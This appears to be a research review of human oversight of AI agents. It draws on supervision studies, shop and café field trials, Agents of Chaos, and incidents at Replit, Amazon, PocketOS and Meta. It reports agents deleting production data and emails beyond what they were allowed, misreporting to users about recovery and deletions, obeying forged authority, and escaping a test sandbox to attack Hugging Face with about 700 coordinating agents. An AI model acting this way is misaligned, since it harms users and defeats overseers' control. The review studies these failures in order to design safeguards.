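Software has so far been poor at detecting the right moment to interrupt an agent. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) compared several kinds of trigger with the points where human annotators would have interrupted a coding agent. A small model acting as judge never interrupted. Larger models that read the whole record scored about 0.17 to 0.40 on a measure that penalises both missed and needless interruptions, where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that human judgements of the right moment are unreliable, so the low scores may partly reflect the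 lack of an agreed answer.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

The studies above tested people for a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argue that supervision gets worse the longer people do it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents can do irreversible harm, and developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to oversee agents while they run.
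2. That person also has her own work to finish and receives more information than she can follow. She relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.
3. Because the agent does the work, she loses the practice and knowledge she needs to judge it.
4. Developers may treat her hasty approvals as a sign of success and train later agents on them, which rewards output that is easy to approve without thinking.

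Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user studies support the second step of their argument well, but the third has less direct support. For that step, they rely on people's own reports, research on other kinds of automation and studies of generative AI, including one that measured brain connectivity while people wrote essays. None of this evidence comes from following supervisors of agents over months to see whether they catch fewer errors. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Such reports suggest fading attention, which a break might restore, but don't establish a loss of skill. The training loop in the fourth step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

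Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to do it. They also respond to the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that explanations need attention too and can inspire misplaced trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured higher confidence in wrong answers, which is consistent with this argument.

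The paper's proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI. Several of these ideas come from other fields, and the paper doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. It also warns that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

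### Approval or the ability to intervene

An opposing view is that a supervisor doesn't need to approve each step as long as she can intervene when something goes wrong. Experienced Claude Code users seem to work this way, since they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, goes further and argues that stopping doesn't have to depend on a person. A machine can stop itself and then call someone, or override the person, as certified flight-control systems already do. The article calls the human supervisor "a fragile instrument" and rejects oversight as the starting point for rules about stopping.

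This view avoids the fatigue of constant prompts, but a person must notice that something is wrong before intervening, and only 8.6% noticed in the study by Li and colleagues. In early interviews by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. With an approval prompt, the agent stops at a particular action, so the person knows when to check but may still make the wrong decision.

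Whether a person should approve an action beforehand or only be able to intervene depends on the action. The ability to intervene is enough if the agent mislabels a product, because the owner can correct it the next day, but if it pays a stranger, she may be too late even if she notices within a minute. Mitchell and colleagues don't defend approval of every step either, and want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on a person for those decisions.

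### Comparing designs for control

| Design | Use in the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for consequential actions | The owner confirms refunds above £50 | Tested by Yan in a similar form: fewer prompts, but people approved 46% of the overreach |
| Staged plans | The agent pauses after it lists the recalled orders | Tested by Zhou and colleagues: 13.5% less time, with no measure of missed errors |
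| Stop outside the model | Software ends the run and disables the payment credential | Tested by Hossain and colleagues as an automatic block, without a person |
| Undo | A refund waits ten minutes, during which the owner can cancel it | Proposed by Yan for reversible actions |
| Escalation to a named person | Disputed refunds go to an experienced colleague | No test in the studies above; Mitchell and colleagues recommend only that overseers have expertise and don't benefit from approving |

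A stop has to be enforced outside the model, because a typed "stop" only adds more text to the context. One agent kept deleting a researcher's emails after she told it to stop. Hossain and colleagues tested an enforced stop, using a monitor that tracked which files came from which data and blocked an action if it broke the user's instruction or if evidence was missing. In 120 attack runs with each of two small models, the monitor reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks with the monitor. When parts of the record were missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

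These results support using software to block recognisable violations, but they don't show how well a person would use a stop button. Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. If the owner halts the kettle recall after 12 of 26 refunds, she needs a reliable list of the 12 before anyone resumes. Otherwise, some customers may receive two refunds and others none.

An agent that is refused one action may find another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* discusses what "deny" means in that case. If the owner refuses a refund, the harness should also prevent the agent from issuing a voucher for the same amount. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, proposes that people oversee changes to the terms of delegation while an agent runs, instead of individual actions. The harness would then notify the owner when the agent first moves from refunds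 to vouchers, but not about each refund.

Undo gives the owner more time to catch a mistake, because she can still reverse it after the agent has acted. A short delay before a payment becomes final can give her a similar chance to stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed, so that users can focus on the actions that can't. None of these measures helps with an error that nobody notices.

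Naming a person for escalation helps because if the agent sends a doubtful refund to a shared inbox, everyone may assume someone else will deal with it. The named person needs to know enough to judge the claim, have the authority to stop the run, and gain nothing personally from approving it. She also has to be available, so the harness should hold the refund until she answers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

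Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, will require some of this for high-risk AI systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

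These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's requirements cover noticing, understanding and stopping, but Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do this at each decision. A company could give a recruiter a clear display and the power to override every ranking, and she might still miss half of the errors, as the participants in the Magentic-UI study did. To measure how many she misses, the company would have to plant known errors in the rankings and count the ones she catches.

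## Field trials lasting days or weeks

In a field trial, researchers give an agent a real job or real accounts and watch it for days or weeks, long enough for its mistakes to build on each other. In the supervision studies, people watched an agent for only a single session. Benchmarks usually start each run from a clean state, whereas a shop owner might keep her agent running for a month without resetting it.

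An agent's notes can lead it to repeat a mistake. A month of emails and tool calls may not fit in the context, so the agent has to keep notes and read them later. Suppose a shop's agent gives one angry customer 10% off and notes that loyal customers get 10% off. A week later it reads the note as policy and gives the discount to anyone who mentions loyalty. If the owner objects but the agent doesn't write that down, it may start giving the discount again.

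Field trials also involve real people and real money. People try again after a refusal and tell their colleagues what worked. Money lost during a trial cannot be restored from a backup.

### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

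Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business, but the office shop had customers who haggled. They persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

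One employee questioned the agent's 25% staff discount, since 99% of the shop's customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. This is an example of drift, in which an agent departs over time from its instructions or its own earlier decisions. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the substantial problems of the first phase.

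A stranger episode began on 31 March, when the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after recording a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained that the episode was an April Fool's joke. That meeting never happened either, so the recovery isn't evidence that the agent had found its error. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

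### The second phase

Anthropic changed many things at once for the second phase. Its December report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had a customer records system, a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could send payment links to collect money before ordering anything. Its instructions were to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to take part in every purchase.

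Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes. But customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, and Anthropic didn't test the old model with the new tools for comparison. The new setup clearly did better overall, but the results don't show how much each part contributed.

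A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full revenue from a sale, a loss that tracking discounts alone would have missed. Seymour Cash approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more successful, partly because its role was clearly separate.

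The shopkeeper agent and its chief executive agent were both ready to agree to a contract that fixed the January price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although this was below California's minimum wage and the agent had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases, the agents dropped the plan only after a staff member objected.

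### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders test both versions for three weeks in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

According to the Journal's own account, which To Vima republished, the first version kept to its rules while only a few people could write to it. The newspaper then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them needed more than 140 messages to persuade the agent to give everything away for a day. Another cited an invented company rule, and the agent set all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the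 PlayStation.

After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. It refused to cut prices for a while. Then a reporter presented forged documents in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context may have filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and limits. That would be a form of drift. But the number of people pressuring the agent also grew from a handful to nearly 70, so the trial can't separate the effect of time from that of more attackers. The forgery might have fooled a newly started agent too. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use.

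The $80 limit covered the agent's purchases, but the checkout software let it set a price of zero. A minimum price in that software would have been an enforced boundary that forged board papers couldn't change.

### Shops and cafés in 2026

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. The company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent is $7,500 a month.

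SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and found a worker at the last minute. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna later told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell, and that it repeatedly ordered too many candles.

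Months into the trial, Luna also lost track of its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy it had written. The dismissal may have been justified, but owners may find that a rule the agent has made has no effect weeks later unless someone else remembers it.

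Andon Labs' café in Stockholm uses an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. PC Gamer also reports an order of 3,000 rubber gloves and repeated mistakes with the bread order. The staff had to explain why they couldn't cook the eggs, which a simulation would have counted as stock.

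Neither business has done well financially. By May, the café had sold over $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). bzh.life, a Ukrainian site, relays a Bloomberg report that Andon Market lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, and that Luna estimated the shop needed about $500 a day in income to break even. Rent is about $250 a day. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

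These losses are weak evidence that the agent is unreliable. A careful human manager could also lose money selling candles and books at that rent, and SFist reports that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. The missed shift and the forgotten policy are stronger evidence, because in both cases the agent failed at something it had set out to do.

### Agents of Chaos

The shop trials mostly tested business sense. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with broad access to a computer stay loyal to their owners. They gave each of six agents its own isolated virtual machine, with email, the chat service Discord, stored files and a shell that could run almost any command. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The harness, OpenClaw, kept long-term notes and daily logs for each agent, and the agents could rewrite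 these files and their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

Each agent's instructions named its owner, but nothing enforced this boundary, and the agents obeyed almost anyone whose request didn't look harmful. The two Claude agents listed files, ran commands and transferred data for a researcher who had no authority over them. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

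The two Claude agents had the same owner, but when the same researcher asked each to move a file, one complied and the other refused. The agent that refused later warned the other in a shared chat, and the other announced that it would stop complying with such requests. Agents can also spread problems by sharing information. In another case, Ash stored a link to a document that an outsider could edit, followed harmful instructions that the outsider added later, and passed the link to another agent.

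The example of disproportionate action began when a researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account. It asked the researcher twice for confirmation and went ahead, although the researcher had no right to approve the reset. Ash then had no access to email until its owner reinstalled the software. Shapira and colleagues later describe the reset as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the damage. The reset removed only the local set-up, and the email with the password was still in the online mailbox, although Ash had reported it deleted.

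Ash also made misleading reports in a case that mainly tested emotional pressure. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them dismissed each remedy it offered and pressed for a larger one. Some of Ash's concessions were real, such as removing the names from its files, but it also declared that the record was gone while the names were still in the current session's context. More than a dozen times, it announced that it would stop responding and then answered the next person who wrote. It couldn't keep that promise because the harness passed every new message to the model and Ash had no way to mute the chat. As with the kettle recall, people found the errors by checking the agent's reports against other evidence.

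The agents also resisted many attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender, ignored instructions hidden in images or encoded text, and would not alter stored emails directly. Shapira and colleagues didn't document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their cases.

### Which failures the changes repaired

| Failure | Attempted remedy | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Purchase prices in the inventory, research before each offer | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in Anthropic's offices |
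| Giving discounts on request | Stricter instructions, a supervising agent | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds and store credits rose |
| Believing false claims of authority | Newer models, a supervising agent | Sonnet 4.5 accepted forged board papers |
| Forgetting decisions | Customer records, reminders | Luna, a later agent, forgot its own staff policy |
| Reporting things that never happened | Newer models | Luna claimed to have ordered tea |

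Tools and procedures worked best where the agent could look up the right answer. The inventory shows what the shop paid for a cube, so requiring the agent to check it prevents most sales at a loss. But the agent had no record in the shop to check whether a board had really met, so with a newer model, people may only need a better forgery to deceive it.

Shapira and colleagues similarly separate failures that ordinary engineering could fix from those that come from how the models work. A tool for deleting single emails would have removed the reason for Ash's reset. Software can recognise an owner by the chat account's permanent number instead of its display name, which anyone can change. But the agent must still read messages from other people, which leaves it open to prompt injection. The researchers expect this weakness to remain even if developers add such checks. Their argument is strongest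 for what the model requests. The harness could still refuse to run a shell command unless the instruction came from the owner's account, though this would make the agent less useful to everyone else.

### Few agents and no control group

Nobody ran the office shop with a human manager serving the same customers, or ran several copies of it at the same time. We therefore cannot tell how many of the agent's mistakes a new human shopkeeper would also have made, or how much the results would vary from month to month.

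The evidence on drift has the same gap. Researchers could measure drift by sending identical requests to an agent that had run for a month and to a fresh copy with the same instructions, but neither Project Vend nor *Agents of Chaos* made this comparison. Both describe lapses during long runs, which are weaker evidence of drift than a failure rate that rises with time.

Many participants also wanted the agents to fail. Anthropic's employees and the journalists enjoyed outwitting the shopkeeper, and Shapira and colleagues had invited people to attack. Like the large red-teaming competitions, such trials are good at finding weaknesses, but ordinary customers would probably find fewer. The published stories favour the most striking events. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and did not try to estimate how often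 they occur. *Agents of Chaos* and the vending trials predate Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether those models would make the same mistakes.

The agents worked less independently than the length of the trials suggests. People at Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and helped with permits. In *Agents of Chaos*, people started most of the actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The researchers once overestimated the agents' independence when two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation. Their alarmed owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then deliberately set up such an exchange, which lasted at least nine days.

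## Incidents in production systems

The people in the following incidents wanted their agents to succeed, unlike many participants in the field trials. They had connected the agents to production systems, the live systems that they or their customers depended on. Published accounts from reporters, the people involved and their suppliers partly disagree about dates, recovery and blame.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

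In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. The agent ran commands that deleted the live database, despite a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to stop all changes to the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

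The agent probably deleted the data on 17 July, although the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July. In a post on 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin described the deletion as part of "yesterday".

Lemkin discovered the loss himself, and the agent then gave him false information about it. According to SFist (2025), he complained that it fabricated reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation offered a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that included database changes. The AI Incident Database also records the agent's claim about recovery as incorrect. Someone whose agent has deleted data should therefore ask the supplier, rather than the agent, what can be recovered.

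Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive apologised. According to Geeks Around Globe, the company then separated databases and made rollback safer. The freeze had been stated but not enforced, so the agent could still run destructive commands on live data during it.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the report, which CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes, the agent had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon never published its internal report. The Decoder quotes a senior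 employee who said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

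The Financial Times and Amazon disagree mainly about which cause to blame for the outage. Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a duration. If the Financial Times is right about Kiro's action, the outage required both a destructive choice by the agent and a role (a set of permissions) that allowed it.

Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that the role was dangerous whoever used it, but not that an engineer with the same role would have been as likely to delete the environment. The newspaper's sources don't establish that an engineer would have been less likely to delete it either, since one in a hurry might have done the same. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. The internal report might settle the question.

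Employees told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March, the dispute widened to include outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

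Amazon replied that only one of the shopping-site incidents involved an AI tool and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon is using a very narrow definition of cause, since the engineer might not have made the mistake without the advice. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, sees Amazon's rebuttals of 20 February and 11 March as a shift from informing people to "coping".

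### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
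2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Its backups disappeared with it.

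The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but when customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Press accounts differ on the dates. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) implies that the deletion happened on a Saturday. But Crane's text places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway post of 23 April, so the date was 24 April 2026. He wrote that he still had no answer about recovery more than 30 hours later.

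Railway recovered the data that weekend. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but Cooper counts from when he and Crane connected. PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement that the data was back.

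The backups survived, although the first reports suggested they had been destroyed. Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane couldn't have known this, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

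Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. His reply only partly answers the complaint, because a token limited to the production project could still delete the production database unless it also limited the type of action.

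Railway already had evidence that the API was dangerous. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replies that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website. The customer described the mistake as his own and mentioned no agent. The case therefore supports the view that the API's design was a major cause of the later incident, because it turned an ordinary mix-up into permanent data loss.

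Since then, deletions through the API have also been reversible for 48 hours, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirms. The company now also delays deleting backups, and plans to make the choice of token clearer. It recommends a dedicated connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool or find an old token on the same computer, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

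### The agent's confession

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this answer as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it after the deletion. The same applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

The rule the agent quoted about destructive commands concerned git, a version control program, and didn't mention cloud storage. A broader rule prohibited guessing. The written rules therefore covered the case only in general terms, and nothing in the software enforced them. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

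The execution record is better evidence of what happened. Crane later went through it on video, according to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*. He argues that a better model wasn't the solution, because he was already using the one he considered the best available, and that the services an agent connects to should enforce the limits. The incident supports the second point well, but it is weak evidence on the first because one failure doesn't show how much more often a weaker model would fail.

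### The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval.

Yue noticed while the agent was deleting her emails. She tried to stop it from her phone, failed, and ran to the Mac mini it was running on. She described this in a post on 23 February, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, but Yue describes watching the deletion in her post. It is unclear whether she got the emails back.

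*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the harness replaces older parts with a shorter version. If that version leaves out the instruction to wait, the model continues as if Yue had never given it.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that test probably couldn't reveal the problem because a small inbox may never fill the context window. The shop owner's 299 correct refunds would have the same weakness as a test if she checked them in short sessions and then let the agent run for a month.

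The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. But this promise is only text in the context, so a later compaction could remove it too.

### Comparing the four incidents

| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | OpenClaw inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated boundary | No changes during the freeze | None reported | Never guess; no destructive git commands | Wait for approval |
| Enforced boundary | None that stopped the deletion | Access controls, which Amazon says were misconfigured | None on deletions through the API | None on deletions |
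| Credential scope | Included the live database | A misconfigured role | The whole Railway account | Included deleting email |
| Reversibility | Rollback available, though the agent denied it | Service interrupted, reportedly for 13 hours | Full recovery after about two days | Unclear |
| Time to intervene | None, since Lemkin found out afterwards | Unclear; engineers reportedly didn't intervene | Nine seconds | Enough to reach the computer, but not to save 200 emails |

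If the agent had been able to reach only a development copy, the same commands would have left Lemkin's live data intact. Rollback only reduces the harm, because it discards every change made since the last checkpoint. It also helps only if the user knows it is possible, and Lemkin's agent told him it wouldn't work.

According to the Financial Times's account of the Kiro outage, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented it. Peer review might also have prevented it, but only if the reviewer had recognised the danger. People in the supervision studies often approved harmful actions. The outage stayed within one region, which limited the harm.

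A token that could only change web domains would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. With the 48-hour delay that Railway added later, the deletion could still have interrupted the service, but Crane could have reversed it himself within minutes. He suggests requiring a person to confirm such deletions through a separate channel, such as a text message. This would help if the message named the production database, because the agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone who saw just that string might have assumed, as the agent did, that it belonged to staging.

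Lemkin's agent was working during a freeze and Crane's was on a staging task, so neither needed permission to delete production data, and their owners could have removed it with little downside. Yue's case is harder because she might have wanted her agent to delete emails after she approved its suggestions. A read-only credential would have prevented the loss but left her to delete everything herself. It would have suited the task better for the harness to hold each deletion until she confirmed it. A stop button that worked from her phone would only have reduced the number of emails she lost.

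Repeating the instruction after each compaction might also have prevented the deletions, but only if the model had followed it. The PocketOS agent could apparently still quote its rules after the deletion, so keeping a rule in the context isn't always enough.

The incidents also suggest that a supervisor cannot always rely on being able to intervene in time. Crane noticed the loss quickly, but no one can read, understand and stop an API call within nine seconds. Yue was watching and still had to run to another computer to intervene. For deletions as fast as these, a person can help only if software holds the action before it runs or makes it reversible afterwards.

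### The Melbourne gym booking

In August 2026, an agent deleted the gym reservation of someone who had no connection with its owner. The owner, an Australian man named Andrew who works for a company that sells AI products, was testing OpenClaw with a Claude model. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he asked the agent to book a gym class, and it booked months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) locates the gym in Melbourne.

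Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked an AI agent about moving up. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list. Some reports say that this put Andrew first, but according to the agent's message, quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he moved from fourth to third. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while Schneier reports that he asked only whether it was possible. In both accounts, the agent removed another customer without his approval.

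The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software never checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking. The agent could therefore cancel the stranger's place without stealing a password or bypassing a security control. The agent described the cancellation as a test of whether the system would allow it. It couldn't reverse the cancellation when Andrew asked, and he then had it report the flaw to the software's supplier. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, cites the case as an example of an agent completing a task in a way its user hadn't intended or approved.

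The gym could have prevented the harm by checking who owned the booking. Andrew could also have required his agent to ask before cancelling anything, but that would have protected the stranger only from his agent. The shop owner has the same problem as the gym whenever customers send agents to her website. She can't control the instructions those agents receive, so her software has to verify that whoever cancels an order is the person who placed it.

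### Why case reports don't give failure rates

A single well-documented incident is enough to establish that a type of failure can happen. In the PocketOS incident, an agent on a staging task searched for a credential and used it on production data. The incident report identifies the conditions that made this possible, so other companies can check their own computers for the same kind of token.

The incident doesn't show how often agents delete production databases. Crane would have written the same post whether this happened once in 1,000 sessions or once in ten million. Calculating a rate requires the total number of sessions in which agents had similar access, including the uneventful ones, which people rarely write about.

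Publicly known incidents aren't a random sample of failures. Lemkin and Yue had audiences who could spread their stories, and a deleted database is more newsworthy than an incorrect stock list. Companies may keep other failures private. The public learned about the Kiro outage only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

Case reports also can't show whether agents are worse than people at the same work. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April made a very similar mistake and didn't mention an agent, but two cases are too few to show whether agents or people make it more often.

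Railway's new recovery period could help answer this question. The company could count how many deletions customers reverse within 48 hours and compare those made by agents with those made by people. It could tell the two apart only if agents used their own credentials.

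## Incidents in laboratory tests that reached outside systems

Developers and evaluators keep records of test runs even when nothing goes wrong, so they can work out how often an agent acts on outside systems, which readers of scattered case reports can't do. But someone has to search the records to find the incidents. In several cases that came to light in 2026, an agent had broken into a real company's systems and the agent's developer didn't notice for weeks or months.

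### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put the agents in an isolated sandbox, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which also discloses similar cases at Anthropic.

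METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

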